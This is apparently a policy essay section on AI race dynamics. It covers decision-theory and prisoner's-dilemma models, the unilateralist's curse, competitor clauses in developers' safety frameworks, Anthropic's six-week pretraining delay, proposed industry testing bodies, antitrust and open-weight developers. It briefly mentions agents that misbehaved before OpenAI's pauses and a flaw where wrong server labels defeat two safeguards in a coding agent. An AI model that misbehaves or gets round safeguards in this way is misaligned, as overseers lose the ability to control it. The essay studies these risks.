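Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Suppose that OpenAI's employees send executives 50 serious written warnings a year, and three of them come before an incident. Reporters investigating the incidents will find those three, and readers will wonder how anyone could have ignored them, but the executives had to pick them out from all 50. Plenty of models that seemed "slightly off" to testers must have turned out to be fine. But this excuse works better for the testers' vague unease about GPT-4o than for the emails about monitoring, because the executives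 could have checked whether the monitoring was adequate before anything went wrong.

It is even harder to tell what a required failure analysis would have changed. An analysis of the GPT-4o update would have included both the testers' doubts and the favourable A/B test, and the same people might have read it and launched anyway. For the 2026 tests, an analysis could have forced executives to write down why they accepted the gap in monitoring. Some people behave differently when they have to sign such a statement, but NASA's managers signed a waiver for the shuttle's booster joint and kept flying. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows only that a company can stop a release without, as far as outsiders know, having written a full safety case.

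A developer could learn much more from its own history by keeping a dated log of every written objection to a launch or test, with the response and what happened next. The log would have to include objections where the predicted problem never occurred, so that a reviewer could compare how often launches went wrong with and without a warning. It should also record the decision executives were leaning towards before they read the objection. If they hardly ever changed their minds, the company could learn before an incident that warnings had little effect on its decisions.

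## Requirements when many developers compete

A developer that takes a warning seriously may still release its model if it expects a rival to take its customers. In the release example from decision theory, an alarm raised the chance of a serious flaw to 24%. A developer that would bear 40 of the 100 in harm then expects −2 from releasing (0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 40) and 0 from holding, so it holds. But if holding would lose the developer a market worth 5 to a rival, it releases, because losing 2 is better than losing 5. The failure analysis then has no value to the developer, because it will release the model regardless of the result.

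With 5 at stake, a developer facing competition holds its release after an alarm only if it bears more than about 52 of the 100 in harm, compared with about 32 if it has no rival. A developer that bears all the harm would still hold its release despite the competition.

Now suppose the rival also has an alarm about its own model. The table shows what the first developer can expect.

| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
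|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds** | 0 | −5 |
| **Developer releases** | 3 | −2 |

The 3 is the −2 from a risky release plus the 5 that the developer takes from its rival. Releasing is better in both columns, so both developers release and each expects to lose 2, although both would be better off if neither released. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A rule that makes both developers hold after an alarm gets them back to 0. A promise would not be enough, since each could gain 3 by breaking it while the other kept it. If a regulator catches half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 6 to deter this. A rule that requires only the analysis would change nothing, because both developers already know about the alarms.

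### Models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a game played once. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, less than 1 if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

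Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each values the other's safe win half as much as its own. The leader can choose full safety only if its lead is at least 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, it has to cut its safety to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose anything safer, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to win.

Surprisingly, teams can be safer when they know less. If each of two teams' capabilities is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both teams know both numbers, the average chance of disaster is about 42%. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the chance is zero. A team that can't tell whether it is slightly behind doesn't know whether a small cut in safety would put it in front, so the gain from cutting is uncertain. This effect weakens with more rivals, and five teams with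 no information would cut their safety to 0.4.

The model assumes that only one team can win and that safety only slows a team down, whereas in reality several companies sell similar AI systems and customers pay for reliability. It also considers only information about who is ahead, not about what is dangerous. If the coding agent's developer told its rivals that wrong server labels can defeat two safeguards at once, they would learn about a flaw they may share but very little about their place in the race.

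The results differ in later models where developers can react to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities made it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither could check on the other. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found that when developers are alike, making computing power more expensive makes them safer only if performance grows faster than safety as they spend more.

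*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. This division is useful for judging policies, because each policy tends to affect one part. For example, making developers liable for more of the harm reduces the pressure that comes from harm falling on others, while a rule that applies to all developers reduces the pressure from the contest.

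Some models also include the chance that a careless developer gets caught. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that follow safety procedures pay for them and move more slowly, while those that skip them risk a disaster of their own. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that someone exposes the careless developer and nobody adopts its product. Suppose that skipping the procedures doubles a developer's speed, and that two developers share the market in proportion to their speeds. If its rival is careful, a careless developer gets two-thirds of the market instead of half, so skipping the procedures is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. The threshold is higher if the procedures are expensive. An outside reviewer can therefore make a developer more careful, even without finding a flaw, by making exposure more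 likely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from people. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. The game was much simpler than running an AI company, but the result suggests that explaining the danger more clearly may do little to slow a developer that is behind.

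### The unilateralist's curse

A developer may release a harmful model even if every developer cares only about the public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can cause harm by acting alone. Suppose five developers are each considering whether to release a similar harmful model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%.

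Better failure analysis helps here in a way that it doesn't in the prisoner's dilemma, because these developers want to act on what they learn. If it cut each developer's chance of a mistake from 10% to 5%, the chance of a harmful release by at least one of the five would fall to 23%.

Pooling their judgements would help more. If a release needed the agreement of three of the five, the chance of a harmful one would fall below 1%. If each developer wrongly objected to 10% of good releases, the vote would block fewer than 1% of them, whereas giving each developer a veto would block 41%. These figures hold only if the developers' mistakes are independent. Developers that use the same tests will often make the same mistake, and if all five were always wrong together, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% with or without a vote.

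Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people in this position should take account of what the others have done. A developer that is about to release a model after four rivals have held back similar ones should suspect that it is the most optimistic of the five rather than the best informed. But it needs to know why they held back, because they may have found a flaw or may just not have finished. OpenAI's explanation of why it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was useful to other companies for this reason, and the tests that revealed the problem would be even more useful.

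The curse is most serious for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw them after a single wrong release.

### Clauses about competitors

Some safety policies explicitly account for competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

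Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had released a similar one. It had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The clause in OpenAI's framework is a bit narrower than that sounds, since it lets the company adjust its safeguards rather than drop them. A less conspicuous provision has the Safety Advisory Group consider the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's conditions apply to that judgement, so a rival's release could influence a decision without any public announcement.

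Other companies have also made their promises depend on rivals. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic has commitments that work in the opposite direction. It says it will try to meet its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

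The case for competitor clauses is that holding back alone may not make anyone safer. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has created a 10% yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and releasing a second model would raise this to 10.1%. Withholding the second model would prevent very little harm and might deprive defenders of a useful tool. It is also better for a company to state the exception openly than to make a strict promise and abandon it under pressure.

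Each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5% above the level left by the last, every developer can say that its own contribution was small, but together they raise the risk by 63%. OpenAI could guard against this by comparing each release with the level of risk before any rival lowered its safeguards. It already compares some capabilities with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

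OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would keep it from sinking below the least careful developer, but OpenAI and everyone else with a similar clause could still sink to just above that level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch approves of the clause on paper but doesn't trust OpenAI to keep the promise. It still prefers having the clause, partly because a company may be more willing to admit to weak safeguards if it can do so without breaking its own policy.

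### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic's original policy made no allowance for what its rivals did. According to Williams and Freund, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone.

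Anthropic's main reason, also shown in the table above, is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) gave some more practical reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the protections that its old policy might have required may be impossible for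 one company to achieve alone. RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The argument from competition gives good reason to think that a pause might fail to reduce total risk, but Anthropic needs to show that it would fail. The old policy had some influence on other developers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that its own staff built better filters against biological and chemical weapons because of the policy. Other developers might also copy a weaker commitment from Anthropic.

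In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he asks people who join the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, objects that racing on both safety and capabilities is a poor trade-off if even the best company's practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are. Recruitment can probably spread a practice that is easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report, but it seems much less likely to persuade a rival to give up a launch.

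### A six-week delay

Nine months after the revision, Anthropic did hold back alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

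Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard than the company could then meet. This is closer to what supporters of failure analysis hope for than OpenAI's pauses in August and September, which came after its agents had misbehaved.

He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree about the delay's effect on capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in their forecasting model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Because research at Anthropic continues during the delay, much of the progress that would have gone into the new model can go on without it.

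The delay could still be useful even if the capabilities arrive at almost the same time, because it gave Anthropic six weeks to improve security before it had a more valuable model to protect. If the forecast is right, it suggests that a developer can postpone a training run without falling far behind, which weakens the argument that no company can act alone. But Anthropic was in a good position to try. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it in September as winning the race, and both the race model and the experiment suggest that leaders can be more cautious than laggards.

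Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The forecasts assume that companies continue to observe the wait as AI increasingly speeds up its own development.

| Measure | Median delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
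|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. But a waiting period has an advantage over a failure analysis when rivals distrust each other, because an inspector can more easily check whether a company used a model before a certain date than judge whether its safety case is convincing. The drawback is that a safe model has to wait as long as a dangerous one.

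### Agreeing on a common standard

Several companies now say they want common rules. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers in the United States.

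Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise and start work before Congress passes a law, but its members would be writing their own rules. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slower pace. A slowdown that applies to everyone also keeps the leading company ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the standard, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere.

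On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared checks on further development. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. The first check would examine how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would pass the check. Downes, an education technology writer, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That is fair because the rule has no numbers, though the companies could still add them.

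OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish how its own scores changed over time. In the race model, scores like these are dangerous because they show the teams who is ahead. But a regulator enforcing a binding rule needs some such measure to know when a developer has reached a threshold. Publishing scores before agreeing on a rule therefore risks making the race more dangerous without helping a regulator. Perplexity could also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside it.

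Lifland opposes relying on safety cases to set the pace for now and sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Contested judgement calls are hard to avoid while the science of risk assessment is so immature. This is a serious objection to relying mainly on failure analysis to slow a race, because each company would have an incentive to write an optimistic analysis that nobody could easily prove wrong. A computing limit is easier to enforce, but developers can't use it to find out which safeguard to fix. The limit could give them time, and failure analysis could help them decide how to use it.

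### Antitrust law

An agreement between competing developers to slow down might be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements that limit competition, since companies that jointly delay better products can hurt customers much as a price-fixing cartel does. Good motives are not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

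Companies could face a lawsuit even without a formal agreement, for example if customers argued that leaders who publicly support a slowdown must have agreed to one in private. Executives often say similar things without coordinating, so public statements alone would be fairly weak evidence. But the risk of a lawsuit may make lawyers more cautious about letting companies discuss launch dates with each other.

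In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Much of the safety information companies need to share probably poses less of a legal problem. Telling a rival about a new way to trick coding agents doesn't restrict competition the way an agreement not to launch before March does.

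A law requiring every developer to hold its release after a failed check would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other. It would also bind a developer that refuses to join a voluntary agreement.

### Who should do the checking

A common threshold helps only if developers apply it in the same way. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. The federal law Anthropic proposes would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient one. Such shopping matters more when developers compete,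 because a company with a strict evaluator could lose customers to one with a lenient evaluator.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has proposed that AI companies, including three or four leading Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find flaws and good reason to look hard for them. They also have reasons to exaggerate what they find and to study the model for ideas, so a neutral body would have to settle disputes and limit what information the testers could keep.

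Finding flaws isn't enough either. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including common ways of measuring risk, a way to tell the right people about a failed check, and a duty to fix the problem. Amodei would go further and let the government use a defined process to block commercial releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects disputes but supports the idea as better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

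### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues on behalf of OpenAI that safety requirements should apply to the few well-resourced companies building the most capable systems, not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. Anthropic also wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This is reasonable for a small company whose model poses little danger, since writing a 60-page risk report could occupy most of its staff.

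A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. If a frontier model can break into well-protected systems today, a much smaller company may be able to build an equally capable one a year from now. A rule for "the most capable systems" would not cover the smaller company's model, because stronger models would exist by then, but it would be just as dangerous as the original. A fixed capability threshold would still cover it. Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on capability instead of computing power, because the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

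Lehane says that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. Open models can also help defenders, who may need to run a model on their own machines. Most of these models would fall below a fixed threshold. But a model that crosses it is a poor candidate for an exemption, because failure analysis can't change anything after the weights are published.

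Foreign developers limit how long any national rule can keep a capability from the public. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a Chinese developer is nine months behind and publishes its weights, a rule that keeps an American model off the market can delay public access to similar capabilities by about nine months at most. The delay is useful if defenders use it to repair the software that the model could attack.

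Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants to slow down while cooperating with China on safety and restricting its access to advanced chips. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so favours pausing research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build advanced AI safely. Rules that bind only American developers could make a large difference if a year or two is enough, but if it takes ten, they would mostly determine which country's developers reach the danger first, unless China adopts similar rules.

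According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller first step than agreeing on a pace. Sharing accounts of real failures requires less trust, and it could give developers in both countries a better list of what to check before a release.
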